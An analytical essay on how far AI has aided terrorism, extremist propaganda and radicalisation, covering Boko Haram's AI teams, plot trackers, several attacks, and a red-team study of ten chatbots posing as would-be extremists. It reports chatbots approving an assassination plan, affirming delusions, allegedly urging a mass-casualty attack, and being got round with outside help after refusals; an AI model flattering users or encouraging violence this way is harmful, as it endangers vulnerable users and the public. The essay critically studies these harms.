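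Before an attack, the teams asked chatbots about weapons, logistics, tactics and how to keep plans secret. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* adds that some questions were about explosives carried by drones. During an attack they asked how to adjust, and afterwards they asked what had gone wrong. One former member told Juelich that a chatbot, which also took spoken questions, was "like a human robot".

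Each faction had some of its most skilled people spend time on an AI team, which is better evidence that its leaders valued AI than anything the members said about it. But leaders can be wrong about what is useful, as Aum Shinrikyo's were when they sent followers to look for plans for an earthquake machine.

### What the fighters could have done without AI

Juelich did not measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's attacks, and she does not claim that any attack would have been impossible without it. In a passage of her report quoted by ASIS International, she describes how improvements in recruitment, intelligence gathering, procurement and communication can combine to allow coordinated drone attacks "that would be impossible with any single enhancement alone". This means that a group needs several improvements at once, but not that only AI can provide them.

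The members' stories are detailed enough to compare AI roughly with the group's other options. In one, ISWAP fighters could not get past the trenches soldiers had dug around army bases. They had seen motorcycles jump over bridges in a film, so they asked AI how to do it. They practised repeatedly, and in their next attack they got across.

In this story, the fighters got the idea from the film and much of the skill from practice. AI explained how to make the jump, which an experienced rider or an online video might also have done. The explanation may have saved them some time and some crashes. Safeguards would help little here, because many people have innocent reasons for asking how to jump a motorcycle over a ditch, as Juelich acknowledges.

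Another former fighter said his side used to rely on numbers and once lost 60 of the 200 men it sent into an attack. With AI's help, he said, it learned that sending 20 is sometimes better. If small units succeed about as often as large ones, this could matter a great deal, because 200 fighters could attack ten places in units of 20.

However, guerrillas fought in small units long before AI, and the loss of 60 men would have given any experienced commander a reason to change tactics. If the commanders would have switched to small units six months later without a chatbot, AI's added harm would be the extra damage done in those six months, not the damage from every small-unit attack since.

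The gain most directly connected with killing is in bomb-making. A former JAS commander said that advice from AI had made the group's bombs more powerful, and AFP reports that chatbots also introduced new types of device. The group had other help here too. Combating Terrorism Center's *Boko Haram Beyond the Headlines* (2018) cites a January 2012 Reuters report in which Niger said that al-Qaeda had given Boko Haram bomb training. Its bomb-makers therefore had about a decade of experience before they had a chatbot. They may still have learned something useful from one, but the commander's statement is an impression, and it doesn't show how much more powerful the bombs became or whether they killed more people.

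AI probably helped fighters most when they captured weapons they did not recognise. Former members said they used it to identify seized military equipment and to learn how to use and maintain it. Experienced fighters can offer little help with a weapon that nobody in the camp has seen before, and its manual may be missing or in a foreign language. A foreign trainer might know how to use it but could be hundreds of miles away. The need also arises often. *Unseen advances, quiet offensives* (Samuel, 2025) reports that ISWAP overran at least 16 military bases in the first half of 2025.

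Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University who has also studied how jihadists use AI, thinks AI is a "force multiplier" that improves abilities these groups already have. He does not think it is creating new forms of terrorism, according to Leiden University's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (2026). This fits the examples well, since motorcycles, raids and bombs were all part of the conflict before the AI teams existed.

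Klein also says that AI allows "trial and error without necessarily having to try". One of Juelich's interviewees said, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." Both statements seem to overstate what the models of 2024 could do. A chatbot can point out an obvious flaw in a plan, but it cannot test a bomb or a motorcycle jump, and the motorcyclists still had to practise. The novices in the Active Site laboratory trial often got wrong advice, even though they used newer models than most of those Boko Haram used.

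Juelich told AFP that the step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions were new. Jihadists already had the internet, foreign experts and battle-hardened commanders. A chatbot can do some of what a foreign trainer does and is always available, but it is sometimes wrong. So far it has not replaced foreign trainers, because the factions relied on foreigners to teach them how to use it and to help when a model refused a request.

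### The resurgence of 2025

Attack counts offer another way to assess AI's effect, besides interviewees' recollections. Samuel counted more than 300 incidents in north-east Nigeria and the Lake Chad Basin in roughly the first half of 2025, after a period of relative decline. *Boko Haram’s intelligence networks fuel its deadly resurgence*, from the Institute for Security Studies, an African think tank, attributes more than 200 attacks and at least 500 deaths to ISWAP since the start of that year. The AI training had begun about two years earlier, so the timing is compatible with a large effect from AI.

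But the ISS attributes the resurgence mainly to espionage. Both factions usually spy on a target before they attack it, and an informer, unlike a chatbot, can tell them how many soldiers are in a base that night. Samuel also stresses the limits of Nigeria's military response. AI may have helped the factions plan better with what their spies told them, but the number of attacks does not show how much AI contributed to the increase.

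A comparison between units would be more informative. If Islamic State trained some commanders a year before others, researchers could check whether the first group began losing fewer men or capturing more bases before the rest did. Even that would be imperfect, because the leaders probably sent their best commanders first.

### How far to trust the former members

The broad account is more reliable than the individual stories. Former members of two rival factions, with different foreign contacts, described much the same arrangement of training, AI teams and restricted access, and they are unlikely to have all invented it. Each story that reporters quoted about a particular gain comes from only one person.

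Memory is also likely to be less reliable about how much AI helped than about whether it was used. A man who attended a training session with a projector will probably remember it two years later, but he may be much less sure whether the idea of sending smaller units came from a chatbot, a commander or an argument after the failed attack. Fighters outside the AI team knew only what their superiors told them, and saying that an unpopular order came from the AI might have helped a commander get his men to accept it.

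Former members could have reasons to exaggerate. Some may have wanted to interest a researcher who had come to ask about AI, and saying "AI told us" can make a person sound less responsible for a bomb. Others may have said too little because they feared prosecution. Juelich's long acquaintance with the movement and her repeat interviews gave her a better chance than most researchers of noticing when a story changed, but neither can show what would have happened without AI.

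The 27 people interviewed had left Boko Haram and were willing to talk, and they included commanders and specialists who were likely to know about AI, so they are not a representative sample of its fighters. Their accounts are good evidence of how the AI teams worked but poor evidence of how often the average unit used the teams' advice. The interviews may also make that advice look more accurate than it was, because any bomb-maker killed by a chatbot's mistake could not be interviewed.

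Most of the models the former members described are now more than two years old. ASIS International reports that the AI companies told the New York Times their safeguards had improved significantly since 2024. Juelich did not test whether the group's methods would still work. The accounts from 2024 could overstate what the factions can do with AI today if the models now refuse more of their requests. The accounts could also understate it, because the models have become far more capable and would probably give better answers to a group that can still get them.

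### Why earlier research found mostly propaganda

Before Juelich's study, researchers generally thought that jihadists used AI mainly for propaganda. In June 2025, GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, called the use of AI by African terrorist groups "emerging, with little sophistication". Its example from ISWAP was using AI to edit videos and written messages. That September, Kozlowskyj (2025) wrote in *ISIS's Adoption of Generative AI Tools* that Islamic State used AI for propaganda, recruitment, social media and cyber operations but worried about anonymity.

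If the former members are right, both descriptions were out of date when they appeared, because Islamic State had been training commanders in the field since about 2023. The researchers had relied largely on what jihadists posted in online forums and Telegram groups. A group publishes its propaganda, but it has no reason to publish a question it asked AI about a captured gun. Juelich's interviews have the opposite bias, since people who planned attacks will talk about attacks. Her study is good evidence that earlier researchers missed an important use of AI, but it does not show whether the factions used AI more for fighting than for propaganda.

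The study also suggests that sceptics were wrong to expect slow adoption of AI, although neither faction has acquired chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some former members told Juelich they were open to using weapons that could kill large numbers of people, but Aum Shinrikyo, which had far more resources, fell well short of killing on that scale.

Other specialists have mostly accepted her findings. Klein told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to find. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, said the interviews also matched her own research, and that terrorists were using AI for "operational assistance", such as surveillance, choosing targets and basic help with bombs. The New York Times reported, however, that analysts and American officials thought AI was unlikely to transform terrorism overnight.

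Hersman also told the Washington Examiner that the interviews alone were "not perfect", and she wants a centre where AI companies and intelligence agencies can combine what they know. That could settle some of the doubts about the interviewees' memories, because a company's records might show what an AI team asked, when, and how the model replied. If Boko Haram was paying for chatbot subscriptions in 2024, the scarcity of violent extremists in the companies' misuse reports is weak evidence that such groups avoid these services.

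Islamic State may have trained other groups in the same way. Juelich thinks this is "likely" because Islamic State routinely spreads technical skills among its affiliates, and knowledge of drones and weapons has long travelled through the same channels. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) treats Boko Haram as just the start. Klein also sees no reason why other groups or ideologies would use AI differently.

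Juelich's report describes Boko Haram as one of the most adaptable violent groups in the world, so a less inventive affiliate could receive the same laptops and lessons and benefit much less. Interviews with people who have left Islamic State's other branches would show whether those branches received the training and kept using it after the trainers left.

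## Propaganda, plots and attacks in which AI was used

Researchers could watch AI appear in Islamic State's propaganda because the group wants everyone to see it, unlike its training sessions in Nigeria, which it kept secret. In March and May 2024, AI newsreaders announced major attacks by Islamic State Khorasan, the movement's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Wells notes that most of Islamic State's AI material came from supporters, not official accounts, and that al-Qaeda and its supporters produced only isolated examples.

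Klepper (2025) reports in *Making nightmares into reality* that Islamic State has used AI to fake recordings of its leaders reciting scripture and to translate messages quickly. Marcus Fowler, a former CIA agent who now runs a cybersecurity firm, told Klepper that militant groups still saw the more sophisticated uses as "aspirational". Tech Against Terrorism, whose first analysis covered 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content, thought extremists were mainly using AI to speed up work that people already did.

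Islamic State had drawn recruits from about 110 countries before it used AI, so faster translation probably did more to save it labour than to reach new audiences. A small group with no translators could gain more from AI translation.

### How much of the propaganda AI makes

Europol, the EU's police agency, warned in 2025 of "unprecedented levels" of AI-generated propaganda, according to ThreatBeat. The tools had been widely available for only two or three years, so even a modest amount could be unprecedented.

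Counts of posts give a better idea of the scale. *Exploiting the Algorithm*, by Sibley and Bowes, covers seven British far-right groups and personalities on X, including Britain First and Tommy Robinson, in the first months of 2025. Sibley and Bowes found AI content in 62 of 4,664 posts, or 1.3%, though they may have missed some because most of the AI images had no label. Wells cites their figure of about 2% for the British far right, which applies only to the three heaviest users of AI.

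The larger counts of AI use come from elections and mostly cover legal parties and ordinary voters. *Party Equalization or Normalization Through Visual Generative AI* (Kruschinski and Votta, 2026) examines what German parties posted on Facebook and Instagram in the four weeks before the February 2025 election. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) applies a deepfake detector to images that people posted about that election on X, Bluesky and Reddit.

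| Who posted | Share made with AI |
|---|---|
| Seven British far-right groups and personalities | 1.3% of posts |
| All German parties | 1.4% of posts |
| Major German parties except the AfD | 0.4% of posts |
| AfD, the largest German far-right party | 7% of posts |
| Die Heimat, a German neo-Nazi party | 52% of posts |
| People discussing Canada's election | 5.9% of images |

Die Heimat's figure is 39 of 75 posts. The Partei des Fortschritts, a tiny party without extremist views, used AI just as much, so a shortage of designers may explain Die Heimat's use of it better than ideology. Most of the other small parties used no AI images.

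These shares don't measure how much propaganda AI has added. Die Heimat might have published the same 75 posts with stock photographs, in which case AI changed how they looked and saved some work. ISD's *The use of generative AI by the German Far Right* (2025), which identified 883 far-right posts with AI content, similarly calls AI a complement to established strategies and not a "silver bullet", though it says AI lets these groups produce a lot of engaging material cheaply.

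### How audiences responded

In Germany, posts with AI images received about 34% more likes, comments and other interactions than posts without them, with a margin of error from 15% to 56%. Kruschinski and Votta allowed for differences between parties, so the AfD's popularity online does not explain the gap. But they did not allow for the subject of each post, and a third of the AI posts were about immigration, which may provoke more comments whatever picture goes with it. Small parties gained no more from the images than large ones, so the images did not help them catch up.

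EUobserver reports that during the Dutch election of 2025, AI posts on Facebook got about 23 times the median engagement of other political posts, but on TikTok they did worse than posts without AI. In Canada, deepfakes had a modest reach, although realistic ones drew more engagement.

AI propaganda had a closer connection to violence in the British riots of 2024. After the murders in Southport that July, an account called Europe Invasion posted an AI-generated image of knife-wielding men in Muslim dress beside a crying child. It got around 900,000 views, according to CREST. A new TikTok account with AI-made protest posters got 57,000 views, which Tech Against Terrorism attributed to networks of automated accounts. A real photograph or a crude montage from the same accounts might have spread as far, and the view counts don't show whether anyone joined a riot because of the images.

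Recruitment is the most important outcome here, but it has the weakest evidence. Fortune (2026) reports Europol's statement that extremists used AI-powered bots to boost recruitment, but this doesn't show how many people the bots recruited. Without better evidence, a 34% rise in likes is a poor guide to recruitment. Researchers could gather that evidence by asking recruits and defectors what they saw before they joined and who first contacted them.

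### Counting plots

Tech Against Terrorism also keeps a tracker of attacks and plots. By July 2026 it contained more than 30 public cases involving at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths, according to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026). A case qualifies if AI acted as an "operational assistant" in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The tracker therefore includes mass killers who had no political cause, but not propaganda. It counts all deaths in attacks connected with AI use, and most or all of these people might have died without it.

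*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) reports a "notable rise" in plots and attacks in which terrorists or violent extremists used AI for planning. Its database covers such cases from 2025. The attackers used AI to learn, to picture the attack (by generating images of it, for example) and to refine their plans in conversation.

The Middle East Media Research Institute, an American monitoring group, defines AI to include more than chatbots. It counts the New Orleans attack of January 2025 as a use of AI because the attacker wore smart glasses, according to The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025). He killed 14 people, so in a tracker with 70 deaths, including or excluding this attack could change the total by a fifth.

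The EU alone had 45 terrorist attacks in 2025, 22 of them completed, and police there arrested 486 people for terrorism offences, according to World Border Security Congress' *When violence shapes identities in a larger pool of perpetrators*. The tracker's 30 or so cases come from the whole world, so they are probably a small part of terrorism, though the tracker can include only cases where the use of AI is publicly known.

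### Las Vegas, Pirkkala and Delhi

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a decorated American special forces soldier, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself, and seven other people suffered minor injuries. The hotel suffered little damage, according to The Express Tribune's *Generative AI Linked to Vegas Hotel Blast* (2025). Police said he had used ChatGPT in his planning. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 886*, he looked for publicly available information about explosives, ammunition and the rules on fireworks.

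A search engine would have found the same information, so on the public evidence AI added little or no harm. Livelsberger also had years of military training and no group supporting him, so the case is almost no evidence of what AI could do for a novice or an organisation.

The Finnish case is harder to judge. In May 2025 a 16-year-old stabbed three classmates at a school in Pirkkala. GNET describes the motive as misogynist. The attacker had used ChatGPT to help write a manifesto and prepare. Varga (2026), in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, says he or she used it over six months, but an earlier version of the article, HSToday's *The Counterterrorism Threat Blind Spot*, gives four months and hundreds of sessions.

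The teenager could have found any necessary facts with a search engine, but it would not have drafted a manifesto or replied hundreds of times. Another person on an extremist forum could have done both, although no group seems to have been involved. AI's contribution depends on whether months of conversation made the attacker more determined or the attacker was already determined and used AI as a convenient tool, and the published facts do not show which is true.

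The Delhi bombing is the deadliest of the three cases and the only one involving an organised group. On 10 November 2025 Umer Un Nabi, a doctor and university lecturer, set off a car bomb near the Red Fort, killing himself and 11 others. India's National Investigation Agency has charged ten people and links them to a revived cell of Ansar Ghazwat-ul-Hind, a Kashmiri jihadist group linked to al-Qaeda. It alleges that one of them, Jasir Bilal Wani, learned about explosives and rockets from YouTube and ChatGPT, according to The Week's *Were ChatGPT, YouTube used for Delhi Red Fort blast?* (2026). The agency calls this the "democratisation of terror technology".

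The phrase fits YouTube as well as ChatGPT, and the group had other advantages. According to a later report by The Week (2026), Nabi began reviving the cell and training recruits in early 2022, months before ChatGPT existed. IANS's *Red Fort bomb blast case* describes how the members bought their own materials and experimented repeatedly. Those experiments gave them the practical experience that Aum Shinrikyo's biologists lacked.

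AI's contribution to the Delhi attack should be measured against what the same cell could have done without ChatGPT, given YouTube, money, a doctor and time to practise. ChatGPT may have saved the cell some failed experiments, or prevented an accident that would have ended the plot. Or it may have repeated what the videos had already shown. The NIA's allegations, which a court has yet to test, do not distinguish what the cell learned from ChatGPT from what it learned from YouTube. If the cell would have built the same bomb anyway, AI added no harm, even though a tracker that lists Delhi would count at least 11 deaths.

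Before the Delhi attack, Wells had reviewed three public cases, including Las Vegas and Pirkkala. Wells thought it unclear whether at least two of the three were terrorism.

### When a chatbot replaces a planner

AI could also change the role groups play in attacks by individuals. Islamic State used to have "virtual planners", people in conflict zones who contacted sympathisers on social media and urged them to attack. Rueben Dass told DW that chatbots had not replaced these people, but that some lone attackers now turned to ChatGPT for that kind of support.

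If human planners coached some lone attackers, AI should be compared with those planners in such cases, not with a search engine, which makes its contribution smaller. A planner probably had the stronger motive to push someone into violence, and could offer the approval of a real movement. But a planner could coach only a few people at once, and had to find them first.

The switch could also affect whether the police find out. An intelligence agency can watch a planner's accounts or pose as a recruit. Varga argues that in nearly all the recent cases, existing counterterrorism monitoring could not detect the AI use because the attackers were talking privately to a company's AI product. Varga has developed software that monitors such conversations and so stands to benefit from the argument, but the point about visibility is sound.

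Boko Haram has AI teams, and DW reports that researchers think JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Mali, has used AI to help modify drones. Yuri Neves and Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that fights online threats, found Telegram channels where extremists exchanged prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. But in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, Neves (2026) agrees with Wells that cybercriminals are well ahead of extremists in using AI.

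### If plotters used chatbots like everyone else

An invented example shows how Dass's forecast, of more attacks that involve AI but not many more attacks, could come true.

Suppose 40 young adults in a country plot attacks each year, and half of all young adults there use chatbots. If AI has no effect on violence and plotters use it as much as everyone else, police will find chat histories on about 20 of the plotters' phones. Many of those histories will look incriminating, because people who ask a chatbot about other things will probably ask it about their plans too. Ten years earlier, they would have typed the same questions into a search engine.

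If the share of young adults who use chatbots then rises to three-quarters, police will find about 30 chat histories. An analyst could truthfully report a 50% rise in plots involving AI, even though the total number of plots is still 40.

Many real plotters are also young, and young people are driving much of the growth in chatbot use. Euronews (2026) reports that police in the EU arrested 449 people for terrorism offences in 2024, of whom 133 were between 12 and 20. Even if plotters use chatbots more than the average adult, they may use them no more than other people their age.

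It would be more useful to compare plotters who used AI with similar plotters who did not, to see which group completed attacks more often. But there are few attacks to study. If half of the EU's 45 attacks in 2025 had involved AI, researchers could reliably detect only a very large difference, such as completion rates of 50% and 90%. More careful plotters might also be more likely to use AI, which would make it look more helpful than it was. And if chat logs helped the police stop some plots, AI users could complete fewer attacks even though the AI's advice was good.

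The example shows that we should expect a growing list of cases whether or not AI has an effect. Evidence of an effect has to come from the details of those cases, such as a device the attacker could not have built without AI.

### What the records leave out

Trackers start with people who went far enough to attract the attention of the police or the press, so they miss people who asked a model for help, were refused and gave up. Refusals usually become public only when the user complains. For example, Grok, the chatbot on X, once refused to write an article encouraging people to support Tommy Robinson, and this became known because Robinson's staff protested to Elon Musk, X's owner.

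Records of attacks also leave out people who abandoned a plan. A chatbot might have told them the plan would not work or suggested that they talk to someone, or it might have kept a fantasy going for months before they lost interest. These records therefore cannot show how often chatbots discourage violence, and they will tend to make chatbots look more harmful than they are.

Undetected use lowers the count. An attacker may delete a conversation or run an open-weight model at home, and when two extremists share a subscription, it can be hard to tell which of them wrote what. DW notes that security agencies often do not release details of how a suspect used AI. The true number of cases is almost certainly higher than 30, but even a full count would not show how many of the attacks AI caused.

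### Chat logs as evidence

Chatbot conversations can also help the police. An expert told a British parliamentary inquiry in late 2025 that court filings "increasingly document chat logs" in which suspects ask for bomb-making instructions or a justification for an attack.

In New York, police arrested Michael Gann, a 55-year-old from Long Island, for throwing a homemade explosive device onto subway tracks in June 2025. He said he had "used AI" to help make it. Federal prosecutors have included his use of AI in their allegations, according to AI Incident Database's *Unknown generative AI tool*. In California, the man suspected of starting the Palisades fire had used ChatGPT to generate images of burning cities, and had asked who is legally responsible for a fire started by a dropped cigarette. That is not a terrorism case, but it shows why prosecutors value chat histories, which can contain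 a suspect's thoughts about a crime as well as the facts they looked up.

These records came to light after the event, but at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia there was a warning beforehand. Varga, drawing on news reports and lawsuits, says OpenAI's software flagged a user's account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning". Several employees reportedly recommended telling the Canadian police. The company's leaders decided the risk was not "imminent and credible" and closed the account instead. The user opened another, and on 10 February 2026 killed eight people, five of them students at the local secondary school.

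OpenAI has since said that under its new rules it would report such an account. If it had done so in 2025, the police would have had about eight months to act, although nobody knows whether they would have prevented the shooting. No company could have noticed anything if the shooter had instead written in a notebook or talked to a like-minded friend. An estimate of the harm AI adds should therefore count the attacks that chatbots make easier and subtract those that flagged conversations help to prevent.

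Chat logs may so far have given investigators little beyond what they could get from search histories, which they were using long before chatbots. Because plotters are rare, companies that search for them will also flag many innocent users. Careful plotters also learn from each publicised prosecution to use a model that keeps no record with a company. A teenager acting alone may never hear this advice, which an organised group can pass on to its members.

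## Chatbots in cults and in radicalisation without a recruiter

It is an open question whether any cult has used a language model to write to recruits or question its members, and a cult that did would have little reason to tell anyone. The chatbot cases below all concern individuals who used commercial products without a cult's involvement, so they are not evidence of how much AI could add to a leader's hold over followers.

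Proof that a cult was using AI would probably come out slowly, as it often does with closed groups. In Michigan, a grand jury has indicted a church leader over an alleged forced labour scheme that made millions through church-run call centres. Almost a year after the arrests, Sayles (2026) reported new details in *'Your body belongs to me'*, including texts said to show how the leader controlled young women. A language model could make sales calls and write intimate messages, but a group with unpaid workers has little need to replace its callers, just as scam compounds were slow to replace their captives. AI might add more harm if it let a leader hold private, daily conversations with hundreds of followers, because daily contact takes so much of a recruiter's time.

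### What Jaswant Singh Chail planned before he had a chatbot

On Christmas Day 2021 police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow, and said he had come to kill the Queen. In just over three weeks on the app Replika, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, a companion he had created there, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*.

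The plan was older than the chatbot. The sentencing judge, Hilliard (2023), in *Rex -and- Jaswant Singh Chail*, set out the order of events:

| Date in 2021 | What Chail did |
|---|---|
| Early in the year | Decided to kill the Queen, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre |
| February to April | Applied to the armed forces and the Ministry of Defence Police, partly to get close to the royal family |
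| September | Searched online for "Sandringham Christmas" |
| 9 November | Bought the crossbow |
| 2 December | Joined Replika and created Sarai |
| 22 December | Booked a train to Windsor |

Sarai often responded to Chail with approval. When he said his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it answered "That's very wise", according to *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, a report by Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism law (Hall, 2025). When he asked whether he could act earlier than planned, Sarai reassured him. But it had also told him that his purpose was to live. Chail later told police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds, realised he was not a killer, and gave himself up. Hilliard accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan.

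The chatbot may therefore have encouraged the attack and then helped to stop it. The evidence that it helped to stop it is weaker, because an officer had already seen Chail and started to approach, and Chail gave this explanation two months later, from a secure hospital.

The court heard six days of psychiatric evidence. One of the doctors treating Chail thought his loneliness, depression and suicidal feelings had made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. The prosecution's psychiatrist did not think he was psychotic, but agreed that the chatbot might have reinforced his intentions. Hilliard decided that Chail had become psychotic by Christmas Day, and perhaps as early as September, but that he had thought of killing the Queen before he became ill.

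Chail would have had some encouragement even without the app. Since childhood he had experienced four imaginary figures, three men and a woman, and he told one psychiatrist that they said he was on the right path. He came to believe that Sarai and the woman were the same person. He kept experiencing Sarai in hospital until doctors gave him antipsychotic drugs.

The chatbot did not give Chail the idea or the weapon. It may have given him another reason to die, because he said the prospect of joining Sarai in the afterlife was quite a big motive. It may also have strengthened his resolve in the last three weeks, which could have mattered a great deal if he was wavering.

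### Why terrorism law does not cover a private chat

Hall considered seven ways generative AI might lead to terrorist harm and found radicalisation by chatbot the hardest for the law to deal with. In Britain, a human recruiter who invites someone to support a banned terrorist group commits an offence, but someone who talks privately to a chatbot about supporting it generally does not, because they are not encouraging another person or publishing anything. They can still break the law by preparing an attack or collecting instructions for one.

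By the same reasoning, if the user commits no terrorism offence, the chatbot's builder is not guilty of helping anyone to commit one, even if they designed the chatbot to radicalise lonely people. But a builder who meant it to help with attacks would be guilty.

An organised group could exploit this gap, but Hall knew of no chatbot designed for terrorist radicalisation and saw little evidence of an existing problem that needed a new law. He also thought it would be extremely hard to prove that someone had designed a chatbot to produce terrorist material. If Parliament did act, he would prefer an offence of making software specifically designed to stir up hatred over race, religion or sexuality.

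He worried most about unhappy, isolated people who were already looking for extreme answers and had nobody to contradict them. But he also pointed out that a chatbot's output depends overwhelmingly on what the user asks, so even one playing Osama bin Laden will provide a recipe for lemon sponge if asked. This suggests a chatbot is more likely to deepen an interest in violence than to create one.

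When he wrote, he knew of only one case, Chail's, in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed planning an attack. Others have since come to light, including the Pirkkala school stabbing.

### Ten chatbots and an invented extremist

*Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) is a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism. It tested how chatbots respond to someone who seems to be moving towards extremism, and covered six well-known general chatbots, three companion apps, and Arya, a chatbot from Gab, a social network with many far-right users.

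Two analysts posed as users, and each talked to every system about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants, first as a curious newcomer, then as a convinced believer, and finally as someone who wanted to act. This produced 180 conversations of up to ten prompts each, and about 1,800 replies. The first two prompts in each conversation were fixed. After that, the analysts followed a loose script and could add their own prompts to press a chatbot that gave a harmful or inconsistent answer. Both analysts scored every reply for risk, from 1 (none) to 5 (critical).

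| System | Type | Average risk | Replies scored 4 or higher, out of about 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arya | General, from Gab | 4.2 | 162 |
| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | 22 |
| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | 6 |
| Gemini | General | 1.9 | 14 |
| Meta AI | General | 1.8 | 3 |
| Character.ai | Companion | 1.6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | General | 1.4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT | General | 1.4 | 0 |
| Grok | General | 1.3 | 2 |
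| Claude | General | 1.1 | 0 |

The chatbots other than Arya clearly challenged the user in just over half of their replies and went along with the user in about a fifth. Some replies avoided the subject, as when Replika answered a remark about Jews and the war in Gaza by thanking the user for a pair of jeans.

The chatbots were barely firmer with a user who wanted to act than with one who was only curious. Their average risk score rose from 1.6 for the first reply to 2.1 for the tenth. Nomi's score rose by 1.5 points, and in some conversations Nomi adopted extremist claims that it had rejected at the start.

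The most common problem in the high-risk replies was support for conspiracy theories. The findings on violence are less clear. Dukić and colleagues say that no chatbot encouraged violence and that even Arya argued strongly against it. But they also say that some replies presented violence as a viable and perhaps necessary response.

Some of the companions' extra risk may come from how the researchers set them up. They configured these apps as friends who were "judgement-free" and "edgy", among other things, which probably made the apps less likely to object. The rise in risk over ten prompts is also hard to interpret, because the analysts could press harder once they found a weakness, while an ordinary user might have changed the subject.

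The study cannot show that chatbots radicalise people. The analysts were pretending to hold extremist beliefs, and nobody measured real users' beliefs before and after a conversation. A reply that scored 4 might convince a lonely teenager, or it might bore them or put them off. The experiments on conspiracy theories are better evidence that a chatbot can strengthen a false belief, because they measured changes in real people's beliefs.

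The study also has no baseline, because the researchers did not collect replies to the same remarks from an extremist forum or a human recruiter. Those replies would probably have been much worse than most of the chatbots' replies.

Dukić and colleagues also overstate the chatbot's part in the Windsor case. They say Chail's long relationship with Sarai turned a personal fantasy into a belief that killing the Queen was morally right. But he had a plan, a motive and a crossbow before he first messaged Sarai.

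### Delusions and the chatbots that agreed with them

Some conversations described in court documents were far more extreme than those in the study. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in Connecticut in 2025. The blog Legal Insurrection quotes messages in which ChatGPT told him he had survived more than ten assassination attempts and suggested that his mother was protecting a surveillance device. According to a court filing, the transcripts read like a cult leader teaching a follower.

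The comparison is apt in that cults also turn people against their relatives. But a cult leader has his own aims. According to the same filing, ChatGPT reflected Soelberg's instability back at him "with greater authority", which suggests that many of the ideas began with him.

*Google's AI chatbot convinced a man they were in love* (Angelo, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which a father alleges that Gemini told his 36-year-old son to stage a mass-casualty attack at Miami's airport. If the idea came from the chatbot, this would be stronger evidence of added harm than Chail's case, since Chail had chosen his own target.

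Two other cases concern stalking. An American indictment says that ChatGPT encouraged a man who is accused of harassing 11 women and who called the chatbot his "therapist" and "best friend", according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the 'Haters,' Indictment Says*. In the other, a woman says that ChatGPT encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false clinical reports about her, which he sent to her family and clients. Unusually, her complaint also addresses what he could have done without ChatGPT. It says he could not have produced such documents so quickly or in such numbers, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026).

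These are allegations, and lawyers quote the most damaging passages. Lawsuits are also a poor guide to how often such delusions occur. Losing touch with reality during long use of a chatbot is popularly called "AI psychosis", which is not a clinical term. Dukić and colleagues describe such cases as relatively rare. Chail's is the only case here with detailed psychiatric evidence, and his psychiatrists disagreed about the diagnosis.

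Some people would develop delusions without chatbots, and those who use one may well make it part of their delusions. Chail also heard voices in the static of a car radio. To estimate how much chatbots contribute to delusions, researchers would have to compare heavy users with similar people who seldom use them, and check who was already unwell.

Each person in these cases seems to have developed private beliefs with one chatbot, and none of the cases involved a community of believers. If users came to share such beliefs, they could reassure each other, bring in friends and pressure anyone who had doubts. Such a group would look much more like a cult, even if nobody had set out to found one.

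### What a human recruiter does differently

A chatbot's clearest advantage over a human recruiter is that it is always available. Few recruiters could exchange 200 messages a day with one person for three weeks, and none could do it with a thousand people at once.

Chatbots also tend to agree with people. Dukić and colleagues cite an analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT responded favourably to users' remarks ten times as often as it responded critically. Many of those remarks were presumably harmless, so the figure does not measure support for extremism. A recruiter agrees more selectively, encouraging a person's grievances and arguing with their doubts. Sarai approved of Chail's mission but also told him to live, which a competent recruiter would not have done.

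Agreement of this kind probably matters most for someone who already has a violent idea and wants approval. A recruiter can also start with people who have never considered violence and lead them towards it over several months.

Chatbots are much worse at giving people a group to belong to. A chatbot can act as a friend or a lover, but it cannot vouch for a newcomer or give them a place among other members. Hall suggests that large numbers of chatbots could imitate a supportive group. Chatbots can also send people to real groups. In the study of ten chatbots, the analysts marked 54 replies as directing the user to extremist groups or encouraging them to form one. Arya wrote 45. Most of the other nine were in conversations about misogyny, where some replies recommended influencers such as Andrew Tate.

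Human recruiters also demand attendance, then money or secrecy, and sometimes a crime, as in Aum Shinrikyo's inner circle. A companion app usually requires only that the user keep talking, though the instructions Gemini allegedly gave would be an exception.

A group could use its own chatbot to recruit people, and the chatbot could spend unlimited time talking to them. Hall mentions a theory that chatbots could question people and pass the most suitable ones to human recruiters. Scam syndicates already divide work between junior and senior staff in much the same way.

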